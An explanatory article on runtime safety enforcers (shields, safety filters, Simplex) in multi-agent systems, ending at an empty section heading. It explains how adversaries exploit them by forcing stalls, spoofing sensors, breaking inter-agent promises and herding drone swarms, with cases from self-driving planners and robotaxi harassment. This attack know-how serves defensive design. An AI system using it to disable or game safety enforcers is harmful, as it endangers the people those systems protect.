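# How adversaries exploit runtime enforcers in multi-agent systems

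## What a runtime enforcer does and how it can be attacked

A runtime enforcer is a component that sits between an agent and the world it acts on. It checks each action the agent proposes against a rule, and blocks or replaces any action that would break the rule. It works the same way whether the agent is a human pilot, a conventional autopilot or a neural network. Engineers have built runtime enforcers for cars, walking robots, aircraft, spacecraft and robot arms. Aerospace engineers use the term "run time assurance", machine-learning researchers use "shield", and control theorists use "safety filter".

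Early enforcers each guarded one machine. When several agents share a road, an airspace or a network, each agent's enforcer reacts to what the others do, and a malicious agent can exploit those reactions. How much an attacker can achieve this way depends on how the enforcer works.

### The control loop

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the enforcer as a function that takes the current state of the system and the command the agent proposes, and outputs the command that reaches the machine. In each pass through the loop, sensors measure the state, the agent proposes a command, and the enforcer works out where that command would lead and compares the result with the rule. The enforcer lets the command through unaltered unless the result conflicts with the rule, in which case it substitutes something else. This substitution is called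 an override, and the behaviour it puts in place (braking, holding position, handing over to a simpler controller) is called the fallback.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter is an enforcer, and the agent it oversees is the pilot. It continually predicts the path its own recovery manoeuvre would follow and acts when that path, plus a buffer, meets the terrain. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g, and his aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

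An enforcer also needs a rule for when to return control to the agent. An unlatched enforcer returns control as soon as the danger condition clears. A latched one keeps control until a further condition is met, such as a fixed time passing, a clear course ahead or a reset by a human operator. The rule matters to an attacker who wants to delay a machine, because it determines how much time the victim loses each time the attacker provokes an override.

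### Three ways to build an enforcer

A shield is an enforcer that a program computes from a formal rule and a model of the environment. *Shield Synthesis* (2015) introduced the method, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted it to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial, error and reward. The 2017 paper's worked example is a 100-litre hot-water tank in which the agent opens and closes the inlet valve. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and every valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

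The computation starts from two finite-state machines. One encodes the rule and enters an error state when the rule is broken. The other is a rough model of the tank, in which water enters at 1 to 2 litres a second while the valve is open and leaves at 0 to 1. The program combines them into a product, where each state pairs a state of the rule with a state of the model. For the tank, the product has 602 states. The program then solves a safety game on it. An imaginary opponent picks what the tank does next, within the limits of the model, and the controller responds with a valve setting. The controller loses if play ever reaches the error state. The winning region is the set of states from which the controller can avoid the error state forever, whatever the opponent picks. The shield permits exactly those actions that are certain to stay inside this region. It therefore doesn't let the valve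 open above 93 litres, because the valve then stays open for three seconds and up to 6 litres can come in, which is enough to fill the tank from 94.

The proof covers only behaviour that the model allows. The construction counts any other move by the opponent as a win for the controller, so the guarantee no longer holds if a real tank does something nobody modelled. Newer tools make the yes-or-no test less rigid. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) computes the probability that each action leads to a violation, and the user chooses the highest acceptable risk and the fallback.

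A safety filter does the corresponding job for continuous commands such as thrust or steering. At every step it solves a small optimisation problem to find the command $u$ that satisfies the safety constraints and is closest to the agent's proposed command $u_{des}$. It minimises $\|u - u_{des}\|^2$ subject to constraints of the form $a(x)u + b(x) \ge 0$, where $x$ is the state. The constraints usually come from a barrier function, which is positive wherever the system can still recover and zero at the edge of that region. They let the function's value shrink only slowly, and not at all once it reaches zero. If a driver asks for full acceleration towards a wall when the constraint requires at least gentle braking, the filter brakes gently.

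The Simplex architecture would brake hard in the same spot, because it switches between controllers instead of adjusting commands. It has three parts: a capable but unverified primary controller, a simple, verified backup controller, and a decision module that hands control to the backup when the primary's command would endanger the system. *S3A* (2012), a paper on a security-hardened version, describes the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity" and lists pacemakers, avionics and a fleet of remote-controlled cars among its uses. Auto GCAS follows the same pattern, with the roll and pull-up as its backup. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) point out in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that Simplex interferes more than a shield does, because it imposes one action while a shield lets the agent choose any safe action.

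Even the backup need not be verified in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaced that verification with checks during operation. In such designs, the backup proposes a recovery path and a monitor tests it. If a new path fails the test, the system follows the last path that passed.

### Why engineers use them

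The case for enforcers is strong despite the attacks. In commercial aviation, catastrophic failures must be rarer than one in a billion flight hours, and nobody knows how to prove that a large neural network meets this standard by analysing the network itself. With an enforcer, the proof no longer depends on the network. Hobbs and colleagues stress that the proof gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it after every software update. They add that an enforcer should increase confidence in a system whose primary controller is already somewhat trustworthy.

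The same separation also limits the damage an intruder can do after taking over a controller. A decision module that checks only the commands and the physical state reacts to a dangerous command whether a bug or an attacker produced it. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) relies on this for drones, using the safety controller to bring the aircraft back to a controllable state after a fault or an attack. In one case study by Mehmood and colleagues, neural networks steering groups of simulated F-16s sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

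Training alone is a poor substitute for an enforcer, because a penalty for collisions teaches an agent to avoid them only after it has had some. Training under a shield doesn't remove the need for one either. Könighofer and colleagues trained agents to play a two-player version of the game Snake, with and without a shield, and compared the finished policies. The shield improved performance during learning in every case, but in most experiments the policies learned under it behaved less safely than those learned without it. An agent trained with an enforcer therefore needs to keep it, which makes an attack that disables the enforcer more dangerous.

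### A one-lane crossing and three nested sets

For example, two vehicles, A and B, approach a one-lane crossing from opposite ends. Each carries a shield with the rule that the two vehicles must never be in the crossing at the same time.

Three sets of states describe where an enforcer stands. The safe set contains every state in which the rule holds, here every state except those with both vehicles inside. The recoverable set is smaller. It contains the states from which the fallback can keep the rule intact from then on. Say that B is inside and A approaches at 10 metres per second with brakes that take off 5 metres per second each second. A needs $v^2/2b = 100/10 = 10$ metres to stop. At 8 metres from the line nothing has gone wrong yet, but A will enter while B is there unless B happens to leave in time. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles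 an hour. (They call the safe set the "constraint set" and reserve "safe set" for the recoverable one, which can confuse a reader who moves between papers.)

The trigger set is smaller still. It contains the states in which the monitor does not intervene, and leaving it causes an override. The extra margin is needed because the monitor checks only at intervals. If A's monitor checks every half second and A can accelerate by 2 metres per second each second, then A may cover another 5.25 metres between checks and reach 11 metres per second, from which it needs 12.1 metres to stop. The override therefore has to come at least 17.35 metres before the line. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, build their trigger this way, shrinking the recoverable set by the largest change possible in one control period. They require a margin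 several times as wide before returning control to the primary controller, so that the system doesn't switch rapidly back and forth between controllers.

An adversary can exploit either gap. Between 17.35 and 10 metres, the override fires although A could still stop later, so an adversary can trigger it without creating real danger. Closer than 10 metres, the rule still holds, but the enforcer can no longer keep it from being broken. When no action meets the risk threshold, the tool by Pranger and Könighofer permits the least risky action available, which is sensible but doesn't guarantee safety.

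### Three arrangements for several agents

The simplest arrangement is one central shield that receives every agent's proposed action and checks the combination. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two agents in a row of grid cells. The blue agent proposes to stay, and the orange agent proposes to move left into the blue agent's cell. The shield changes the pair to "stay, stay" and penalizes the orange agent. The shield is designed to change as few agents' actions as possible, but that principle does not determine which agent's action to change. If the cell to the blue agent's left were free, the paper's collision rule would equally have allowed the shield to move the blue agent there and let the orange one proceed. Similarly, if A and B both propose to enter the crossing, the shield has to hold one of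 them back, but the principle does not determine which.

The main obstacle to central shields is that the computation needed to build them grows exponentially with the number of agents. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to compute a central shield for a column of three cars, two of them controlled by agents. They stopped after 12 hours with less than 3% done. When they cut the permitted gap between cars from 200 metres to 50, the central shield took 78 minutes to compute, while separate shields for the same task took 3 seconds.

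With separate shields, the designer must decide what each shield may assume about the other agents. The cautious choice is to model every other agent as an opponent who will do the worst thing physically possible. Pranger and Könighofer support this by grouping the unshielded agents into a hostile coalition, and the resulting guarantee holds however those agents behave. At the crossing, however, this caution can leave both agents waiting forever. A may enter only if B is too far away to arrive before A has left, and B's shield applies the same rule, so when both stand at the line, each is held back because the other might go. In the column of cars, Brorholt and colleagues found that cautious shields did not exist for most of the cars, since no car can stop the one behind from running into it.

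The remedy is to let each shield rely on promises, which are properties that one agent's shield enforces and the other agents' shields assume. To avoid circular reasoning, the method puts the agents in order, and each may rely only on the promises of those before it. At the crossing, B is first in the order and promises never to enter while A is at the line or inside, which B can ensure alone. A relies on this and promises never to enter while B is inside. If both are at the line, A goes. The vehicles exchange no messages on the road because the designers set the order and the promises beforehand.

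Splitting a central shield into independent local ones still rules out some safe combinations of actions. "A enters, B waits" and "B enters, A waits" are both safe, but no pair of separate lists can permit both without also permitting "both enter". *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point in general terms, and tries to recover some of the excluded combinations by letting agents learn which of several pre-certified sets of promises to adopt. Mehmood and colleagues, in their distributed version of Simplex, split every constraint between two neighbours into equal halves, one for each. Their safety theorem requires every agent in the system to run the architecture, so it no longer covers the group if a single agent does not keep its half.

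### Two aims and five points of attack

An attacker may want to break the rule, so that both vehicles are in the crossing at once, or to stop the victim from moving. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, whereas a progress property requires that something useful eventually does. The rule at the crossing is a safety property, so two vehicles that wait at the line indefinitely satisfy it. A proof of safety therefore does not limit stalls, which are losses of progress caused by repeated or lasting overrides. Designers can add a deadline, such as "B enters within a minute of arriving", and Könighofer and colleagues note that shields can enforce bounded requirements like this one. But a shield can guarantee a deadline only if no opponent can prevent the vehicle from meeting it.

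Runtime enforcers can stall agents even without an attacker. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes agents "stuck in place" where the territories of two shields meet, because neither shield has the other's information and both reject harmless moves. An adversary could cause the same stalls deliberately.

Stalls can also compromise safety. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot in their studies thought that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. If so, an attacker who causes enough needless overrides may eventually get the rule broken, because the operators will have switched off the enforcer. The defences also conflict, because a wider margin around the recoverable set makes the rule harder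 to break but an override easier to provoke.

An attacker can target an enforcer in five places. The most direct is the state of the world. The attacker only has to move to a particular position, and the attack works even when every sensor reads correctly and every component works. In the arrangement where B yields, a hostile A can stop at the line and keep B waiting for as long as it stays there. Other manoeuvres aim to push the victim out of its recoverable set.

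An attacker can also spoof an enforcer's sensors, supplying false measurements or messages that the receiver takes for real ones. The enforcer then responds correctly to a situation that doesn't exist. The proof for distributed Simplex concerns the states that the monitors receive, and Mehmood and colleagues assume in their flocking study that each agent senses its neighbours' positions and velocities accurately. Many enforcers check for stale signals and for values outside a reasonable range. These checks catch broken sensors well, but a careful attacker will send false values that stay within the range.

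When one agent's shield depends on another's, an attacker can exploit the promises between them. For example, if a hostile agent B promises to yield to agent A but enters anyway, it defeats A's shield without tampering with it.

In one of the training schemes that Alshiekh and colleagues describe, an unsafe proposal earns the reward of the action the shield substitutes for it, so the agent never learns a policy that avoids unsafe proposals, and it depends on the shield throughout. Their shield also always replaces a given unsafe proposal in a given state with the same action, so an opponent can learn from repeated encounters to predict the override and plan around it.

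The last point of attack is the enforcer's own code. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) states that a Simplex system stays safe only if its backup controller and decision module run correctly in every control cycle, so an operating system fault that crashes either one ends the guarantee. The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for the rule to hold, including hardware, configuration and data. An enforcer makes this base smaller but does not eliminate it. The Simplex designs that *S3A* builds on run the backup controller and decision module on a separate chip from the unverified controller. This comes close to a reference monitor, the computer security term for a checker that no action can bypass and no intruder can alter.

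## Forcing another agent to stop

An attacker can stop a machine by creating a situation in which the enforcer's rule forbids the machine to move, without hacking it, spoofing its sensors or touching it. At the one-lane crossing, vehicle B can do this by driving in and staying there. B promised never to enter while A is at the line, and it keeps that promise by entering while A is still far away. When A arrives, its shield works as its designers intended and holds A at the line for as long as B stays.

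### Why a safety guarantee permits a stall

Improving the shield would not let A enter the crossing, as a short proof shows. Let S be the safety rule that A and B are never in the crossing at the same time, and let P be the progress property that A eventually enters.

1. S does not imply P. If A waits at the line forever, S holds whatever B does, but P fails.
2. No controller can guarantee both S and P if B may do anything. Suppose B enters before A arrives and never leaves. Either A enters at some point, which breaks S, or A never enters, which breaks P.
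3. A controller can guarantee both if B always leaves. Assume that B leaves after some finite time, and that it keeps its promise not to enter while A is at the line or inside. Let A wait until the crossing is empty and then drive through. S holds because A enters only an empty crossing and B stays out until A has left. P holds because B leaves eventually.

Step 3 depends on B's promise as well as its departure. Without the promise, B could keep driving out and straight back in before A moved off, and A would wait forever even though B always left.

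A's progress therefore depends on the assumption that B will eventually leave, and A's designers don't control B. An ordinary driver will leave without thinking about it, but an adversary can break the assumption by staying. A can never be sure that this has happened, because however long B has stayed, it could still leave in the next second. Designers can solve this problem by replacing "B leaves eventually" with a deadline, such as "B leaves within 30 seconds of A's arrival". A's monitor can then detect when B misses the deadline, but it still can't send A into the crossing. It can only start something else, such as a detour or a call for help.

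### What one trigger costs

Many attackers will prefer to trigger an override and leave, because a permanent blockade ties them up along with the victim. The harm-to-cost ratio measures how much they achieve this way, dividing the victim's loss from one override by the attacker's cost of provoking it.

Suppose A is travelling at 10 metres per second when someone steps into its path and out again, which takes that person one second. A's enforcer brakes at 5 metres per second squared until A has stopped, waits 3 seconds, and then lets A accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. Braking takes 2 seconds and covers 10 metres. At full speed those 10 metres take 1 second, so A loses 1 second. Accelerating takes 5 seconds and covers 25 metres, which take 2.5 seconds at full speed, so A loses another 2.5. With $v$ for the speed, $b$ for the braking, $a$ for the acceleration and $w$ for the wait,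 the total loss is

$$\frac{v}{2b} + \frac{v}{2a} + w = 1 + 2.5 + 3 = 6.5 \text{ seconds.}$$

The attacker spent one second, so the harm-to-cost ratio is 6.5.

The ratio depends heavily on the waiting time, which the designers choose. The table shows what A loses under different designs. The attacker uses one second in every case, so each figure is also the ratio of A's loss to the attacker's time.

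| What the enforcer does | Seconds A loses |
|---|---|
| Stops A and waits 60 seconds for a human operator | 63.5 |
| Stops A and waits 3 seconds | 6.5 |
| Stops A and lets it move off at once | 3.5 |
| Slows A to 5 metres per second for 3 seconds | 2.4 |
| Brakes only while the attacker is in the way | 0.9 |

With the last design, A loses less than a second because it never drops below 5 metres per second. Staying longer gains the attacker little. If the attacker stays for 2 seconds, A comes to a complete stop and loses 3.5 seconds by the time it is back at full speed. That is 1.75 seconds lost for each second the attacker stays, which is the highest this ratio gets. After that, A loses one more second for every extra second the attacker stays, so the ratio falls towards 1.

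Latching is therefore what makes brief triggers worthwhile, although designers need it to prevent rapid switching between the agent and the fallback.

Repeated triggers slow A more than the ratio suggests. With the 3-second wait, an attacker who acts each time A regains full speed limits A to 35 metres in every 10 seconds. A's average speed falls from 10 metres per second to 3.5, although the attacker is active for only one second in ten. If the attacker acts as soon as A reaches 2 metres per second, each trigger delays A by only about 4.3 seconds, so the ratio is lower, but A moves only 1.4 metres in every 4.4 seconds. That is well below walking pace, so one person on foot could keep A almost stationary. A learning opponent could discover this timing by trial and error.

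The ratio also grows with the number of people affected. If ten cars are queuing behind A and all eleven cars lose 6.5 seconds, one trigger causes a total delay of 71.5 seconds. The ratio grows most when the trigger stays in place after the attacker has gone. If an attacker spends a minute putting down an object that holds up one car for an hour, the ratio is 60.

### Driving a swarm off course

Drone swarms provide the most systematic evidence that an outsider can exploit a group's caution. In *SWARMFLAWFINDER*, Jung, Ahad and colleagues built a program that flies simulated attack drones near a swarm and searches for ways to make the swarm's mission fail. The attacker knows the mission and the swarm's algorithm but has no access to the victims' hardware or software. The attack drones rely on the swarm's collision avoidance and avoid contact, partly because a crashed drone can't attack again.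 They push a victim backward, chase it from behind, fly between two victims to separate them, or herd the whole swarm from its edge.

The program has to tell whether an attack has produced new behaviour. Jung and colleagues did this by measuring how much each object contributed to each victim's movement at each moment. They reran each test with one object missing at a time (the attack drone, an obstacle or another member of the swarm) and recorded how far each victim's position shifted. The program changed the attack a lot if the pattern of contributions resembled that of an earlier test, and only slightly if the pattern was new, to explore similar attacks. Testers of ordinary software look for tests that run new code, but this doesn't work for a swarm because it repeats the same control loop and a few tests cover most of the code.

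They ran the program for 24 hours on each of four open-source algorithms, with swarms of 4 to 15 drones. A mission failed if a drone hit an obstacle or another member of the swarm, or if the mission took more than twice its usual time. Collisions with the attack drone did not count, and neither did failures caused by the attack drone sitting on the swarm's destination. The program found 4,684 failing runs, which resulted from 42 distinct flaws. The algorithms' developers confirmed all 42.

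Of the 42 flaws, 28 led to crashes and 14 to lost progress. But most of the failing runs, 3,041 of 4,684, ended in a stall or a severe delay. This suggests that a way of delaying a swarm, once found, is easy to repeat. The figures depend on where the program searched, so they can't be used to estimate how often stalls would happen in practice.

In one of the stalls, four drones carry a load on strings past a wall. The attack drone chases one of them, which speeds up and blocks the path of another. The blocked drone stays behind the wall while the leader flies on, because the algorithm measures the swarm's progress by the drones' average position, which is still moving forward. Eventually none of the drones can move. Jung and colleagues reproduced this with real drones in their laboratory. They fixed it with two lines of code that make the leader wait for any drone that falls far behind.

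Another algorithm auctions search tasks and waits for each winner to finish. The swarm makes progress only if every winner eventually finishes, which is another form of the assumption in step 3 of the proof. An attack drone that kept a victim from its task could therefore delay the search until the algorithm's long deadline expired. This flaw accounted for 586 of the failing runs. If the winner had crashed, the algorithm waited indefinitely. The repairs were a shorter deadline and a rule for reclaiming tasks from crashed drones.

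None of the four algorithms had a separate enforcer. Collision avoidance was part of the swarm's own logic, and nobody had proved it correct. A well-modelled shield could in principle have prevented the 28 crash flaws, but not the other 14, because a stalled swarm breaks no safety rule.

*RSFuzz* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made the search more efficient. At each step it scores the swarm on five rules covering distance from obstacles, speed, acceleration, spacing and progress towards the goal. It then picks the drone with the most influence on its neighbours and moves the attack drone to the sampled position that lowers the swarm's score most. In tests on four drones running the load-carrying algorithm, about 2% of missions failed without an attacker. An attack drone at random positions made 278 of 2,000 missions fail, compared with 1,521 for Jung and colleagues' program and 1,803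 for RSFuzz.

All 1,803 were crashes. RSFuzz missed the three progress flaws that the earlier program had found in this algorithm. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to their score, which the obstacle rule dominated in crowded scenes, so the drones crashed before they could run out of time. They suggest giving progress more weight to find stalls. A tester who looks mainly for broken safety rules can easily overlook an attack that stalls drones without breaking those rules.

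Zhou and colleagues also varied how far from an obstacle the drones begin to turn away. When they raised this distance from 15 to 20 centimetres, fewer missions failed, but some timed out for the first time because the drones turned away too early. Jung and colleagues met the same conflict while repairing the algorithm. One of their repairs capped the forces that pull a drone back to its swarm. This stopped drones from flying into walls, but it often left the swarm stuck and needed a further repair.

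### Cars that stop for nothing

Self-driving software has a similar weakness. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) tested planners, the components that decide whether a car cruises, stops or changes lanes. A planner does more than an enforcer, because it chooses manoeuvres as well as vetoing them, but its safety buffers work much like the constraints in a safety filter. Wan and colleagues looked for cases in which the planner gives up a manoeuvre even though the way is clear. The attacker may add only ordinary things that break no traffic rule, such as a box beside the road, a parked bicycle or another car, and may not block the lane, since a car should stop for that.

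The program PlanFuzz checks whether a car's planner is too cautious by testing it under conditions in which the car should keep going. For example, if every stationary object is off the lane and no other road user shows any intention of entering it, the planner must not stop. PlanFuzz moves objects around within these conditions and measures how close the planner's code comes to a decision to stop. It found nine flaws in Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems, in an average of 46 seconds each. A general-purpose testing tool found none of them in 24 hours. Seven of the flaws can stop the car permanently, one can keep it from changing lanes and so from ever arriving, and the ninth causes an emergency stop.

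One flaw in Apollo is that its planner keeps 0.4 metres clear of any stationary object, even one outside the lane. On a narrow urban lane of 2.7 metres, objects just outside the lane on both sides leave $2.7 - 2 \times 0.4 = 1.9$ metres to drive in. The planner's default width for the car is 2.11 metres, so it treats an empty lane as blocked. Autoware's buffer was 1.2 metres. In a simulation with boxes beside the road, the car running Autoware stopped about 10 metres short of them and was still there half an hour later. Wan and colleagues also drove a real car by hand between a box and a bin, and when they fed the recorded sensor data to Autoware's planner, it returned a stop decision for every frame.

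A moving vehicle can have the same effect. Apollo's planner could mistake a car following close behind for one in the neighbouring lane, and it then refused to change lanes. An attacker who kept following could repeat this on every new route. Unlike an attacker who places a box, this one has to spend time on the attack for as long as it lasts.

These results concern software from around 2020, and the developers may have changed the numbers since. The cause is harder to remove, because only one of the nine flaws looked like a programming error. The other eight came from deliberate caution, and Wan and colleagues point out that developers may have tuned those buffers to keep people safe.

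### People who stop robotaxis

Anyone can try to force a robotaxi to stop, even without technical knowledge. In 2023, a protest group in San Francisco encouraged people to put traffic cones on the hoods of empty robotaxis (Fortune, 2023), which made the cars stop (Fortune, 2024). A cone stays on the hood after the protester walks away, so the harm can be very large relative to the effort.

Later cases involved passengers. KQED reported that in 2024 two men stood in front of a woman's Waymo in San Francisco and demanded her phone number while the car waited for them to move. Four Waymo riders told The Washington Post (2024) about harassment or what felt like threats from people outside the car. One said she did not know how to reroute the car when people followed it towards her home.

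Griffith's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* gives the most detailed account. In January 2026 a man in San Francisco stopped a Waymo with three people inside, punched its windows, tried to lift it, and shouted that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. The passengers called Waymo, which said it would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby. After about six minutes bystanders began to cheer the man on, and he moved far enough away for the car to leave. Waymo called the incident a "rare occurrence". Individual press reports can't show how common such attacks are.

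This attack was inefficient by the measure above, because the man spent six minutes delaying the car for six, a ratio of about 1, or about 3 if each passenger's time counts. The delay was the least of the harm. The car's rule kept it from hitting the man but did not protect the passengers from him. Griffith notes that a taxi driver would have driven away. The enforcer treats a stationary car as safe because its definition of safety covers only collisions.

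In Los Angeles, five people on e-bikes surrounded Anders Sorman-Nilsson's Waymo and tried to open its doors. He still told reporters that he felt safer than he would have with a human driver, according to SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026). He reasoned that the car was filming everything and that a driver might have panicked and urged him to hand over his phone or wallet.

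### Defences and what they give up

Designers can limit how long an override lasts by requiring the shield to return control within a fixed number of steps, k. If A's enforcer checks every half second, a limit of four steps allows just enough time to brake to a stop from 10 metres per second. This removes the 3-second wait and cuts the time lost per trigger from 6.5 seconds to 3.5. But no shield can guarantee in every case that control will return within k steps, because B may still be in the crossing after that time. The shield must then either let A drive into B or return control and immediately override A's next command, which leaves A where it was. The limit therefore works against brief triggers but not against a blockade. It also doesn't limit how often overrides happen, and it weakens the protection that latching gives against rapid switching.

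Right-of-way rules settle which of two waiting vehicles goes first, but they don't help against a vehicle that is already in the junction. If the order of priority is fixed, the vehicle ranked first can also hold up all the others. "First come, first served" is fairer, because a vehicle that has crossed must queue again, but it still fails if the vehicle at the front never moves. Apollo's planner follows this rule at four-way stop signs and waits for every vehicle and bicycle that arrived earlier. Wan and colleagues found that it also waited for bicycles parked beside the road, and in their simulation the car waited forever at an empty junction. Apollo had timeouts for such cases, but two parked bicycles were enough to keep the car waiting despite them.

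Even a timeout that worked would be risky, because it would send A into the crossing while a vehicle with priority might still move. A would need to be able to stop again in time. Without a timeout, a car that keeps yielding can be left waiting. Wan and colleagues cite reports that Waymo cars struggled to pull away from stop signs because human drivers kept taking advantage of them.

A fallback that slows the machine instead of stopping it also reduces the time lost. In the table, A loses 2.4 seconds by slowing to 5 metres per second, compared with 6.5 seconds by stopping and waiting. At 5 metres per second, A needs 2.5 metres to stop, so the fallback is safe only while A has at least that much clear road ahead. If B stays in the crossing, A reaches that limit and has to stop anyway.

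Wan and colleagues also suggest adjusting the safety margin to the car's speed, since a slower car needs less room. On Apollo's 2.7-metre lane, a buffer of 29 centimetres instead of 40 would have let the car through. But a smaller buffer leaves less clearance from things that may move unexpectedly, and they warn that it could make the car less safe. They do not specify how to set the margin for different vehicles and roads.

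It isn't always right to keep going, either. SFist notes that Waymo's software has become somewhat more assertive over the years. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* describes a Waymo car that tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles while they were slowing traffic so that officers could clear debris from a freeway. Officers had to block its path. The report gives no cause, so it doesn't show that assertiveness was to blame. But a car that is more likely to drive around obstructions will sometimes drive around one it should stop for.

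A detour avoids the obstruction but makes the fallback more complicated. Two of the swarm algorithms that Jung and colleagues tested used detours, and both detours had flaws. In one, a drone avoiding an obstacle did not check whether its new path was clear, so two drones that an attacker had pushed into a corner collided on the way out. The other picked a new direction at random, which led to crashes and, in complicated surroundings, long delays. Stopping is popular because it is much easier to verify, but it is not safe everywhere. Wan and colleagues warn that a sudden stop on a highway exit ramp may cause a rear-end collision, and that a stalled car outside a fire station could delay an emergency crew. Designers therefore have to choose a fallback that suits the place where it will be used.

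Human help can end a stall that no automatic rule can resolve, because a person can recognise a parked bicycle or a prank. But the time it takes counts as waiting time. In the example above, an operator who takes a minute to respond raises the ratio from 6.5 to 63.5, and an attacker who can stop many cars at once makes all of them wait for the same operators. A remote operator may also be unable to help. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo that got stuck near traffic cones and called for remote help twice. The help made matters worse, and a road crew had to come out, which delayed the trip by more than ten minutes. In the San Francisco attack, Waymo's staff stayed on the line but would not move the car, since moving it might have injured the man. Someone at the scene can do more. In the incident shown in KGO-TV's *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California*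 (2026), a police officer ushered a crowd aside so that a car could move.

The remaining defence is to identify people who deliberately trigger stops and fine or prosecute them. This increases the denominator of the ratio, the attacker's expected loss per trigger. Suppose the penalty is equivalent to losing 1,000 seconds. If one attacker in a hundred is caught, the expected loss rises from 1 second to 11, and the ratio falls from 6.5 to about 0.6. If only one in a thousand is caught, the expected loss is 2 seconds and the ratio is still 3.25. Enforcement therefore has to be fairly reliable before it deters anyone. In the case KGO-TV covered, police had not confirmed any arrests or citations.

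Passengers who misbehave are easier to catch than pedestrians because they are inside the car. Ars Technica's *Two teens learn the hard way not to do toy gun drive-bys* (2026) describes how Waymo stopped a car whose riders were shooting gel beads out of it and called the police, who detained them. Identifying people in the street requires cameras that also record everyone else. Punishing them requires evidence of intent, since a person who steps off the kerb to cross the road triggers the same override as one who does it to annoy. A box beside the road looks like litter, and nobody may have seen who left it there. An attacker who can trigger an override by radio may never come within range of a camera. Penalties also don't protect passengers during an attack, and they are unlikely to deter someone as angry as the man in San Francisco.

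## How one hostile agent affects the enforcers of a group

When several agents' enforcers depend on one another, a hostile agent can harm agents it never comes near. It can break a guarantee that other agents' enforcers rely on. It can also trigger an override in one agent, whose evasive move then forces the next agent's enforcer to act. These overrides can spread from agent to agent even when every enforcer works correctly.

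### When one agent breaks its promise

In compositional shielding, each agent has its own small shield, and the shields rely on promises that the agents make in a fixed order. The method rests on assume-guarantee reasoning, a rule of proof that computer scientists developed for programs with several parts. Write $\langle A \rangle\, C\, \langle G \rangle$ for "as long as A holds, component C guarantees G", and $\top$ for no assumption at all. For three components the rule is

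$$\frac{\langle \top \rangle\, C_1\, \langle G_1 \rangle \qquad \langle G_1 \rangle\, C_2\, \langle G_2 \rangle \qquad \langle G_2 \rangle\, C_3\, \langle \phi \rangle}{\langle \top \rangle\, C_1 \,\|\, C_2 \,\|\, C_3\, \langle \phi \rangle}$$

The designers prove the three statements above the line separately. These statements imply the one below the line, that the three components ensure the safety property $\phi$ without outside help when they run together.

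Brorholt and colleagues adapted this rule to shields. Agent $i$ must guarantee its own property $\phi_i$ on the assumption that every lower-numbered agent keeps its property. To compute agent $i$'s shield, the program deletes every move that would violate a lower-numbered agent's property from the model, then searches for a shield in what remains. No agent comes before agent 1, so its shield is computed on the full model. Without the deletions, many later shields would not exist. But the deletions also create the weakness, because agent $i$'s shield has no response to a deleted move.

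The main example is a column of cars numbered from back to front. In a smaller version, suppose three shielded cars follow a lorry with a human driver. Each car guarantees that the gap ahead of it stays above 0 and below 200 metres. Since a car can't stop the one behind from running into it, car 2 relies on car 1's guarantee, and car 3 relies on the guarantees of both. In the model, cars that collide stop permanently.

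Now car 1, at the rear, rams car 2. Car 2 can't move, so it can no longer keep its promise. If car 3 was 50 metres ahead and drives on at 20 metres per second, the gap passes 200 metres after 7.5 seconds. The proof of car 3's promise no longer holds, because it assumed that cars 1 and 2 would keep theirs. Car 3 may still be safe, since nothing has hit it and it can still follow the lorry. It is in danger only if the lorry reverses, which the model allows at up to 10 metres per second. Car 3 would then have to reverse towards car 2, which can't move out of the way.

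| Car that breaks its promise | Other promises that keep their proof | Other promises that lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 (rear) | None | Cars 2 and 3 |
| Car 2 | Car 1 | Car 3 |
| Car 3 (behind the lorry) | Cars 1 and 2 | None |

Cars 1 and 2 keep their proofs in the last row because their shields already allow for a sudden stop by the car ahead. In the ten-car column that Brorholt and colleagues tested, nine cars had shields. A hostile rear car would remove the proofs from the other eight, while a hostile car at a random position would leave an average of four proofs intact. Designers can limit the damage by putting the agents they trust most at the start of the order, but not in a column of cars, where the direction of travel fixes the order.

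The same paper describes a network of ten chemical tanks that feed one another and two consumers. Tank 9 must never run empty, but its outside supplier can't meet the full demand alone, so its shield relies on a guarantee that the tanks upstream won't run dry. Each pipe carries between 2.15 and 3.15 litres a second. If that guarantee failed, tank 9 might receive only 2.15 litres a second while losing 6.3, which would empty a full 50-litre tank in about 12 seconds.

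These consequences follow from the theorem and the models, and nobody has measured them in an attack. Brorholt and colleagues measured how long the shields take to compute (less than a second for the tanks) and how well agents learn under them. They did not consider adversaries, and every agent kept its shield on except in the unshielded teams they trained for comparison. They wrote the promises by hand and left finding them automatically to future work.

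### How one override sets off the next

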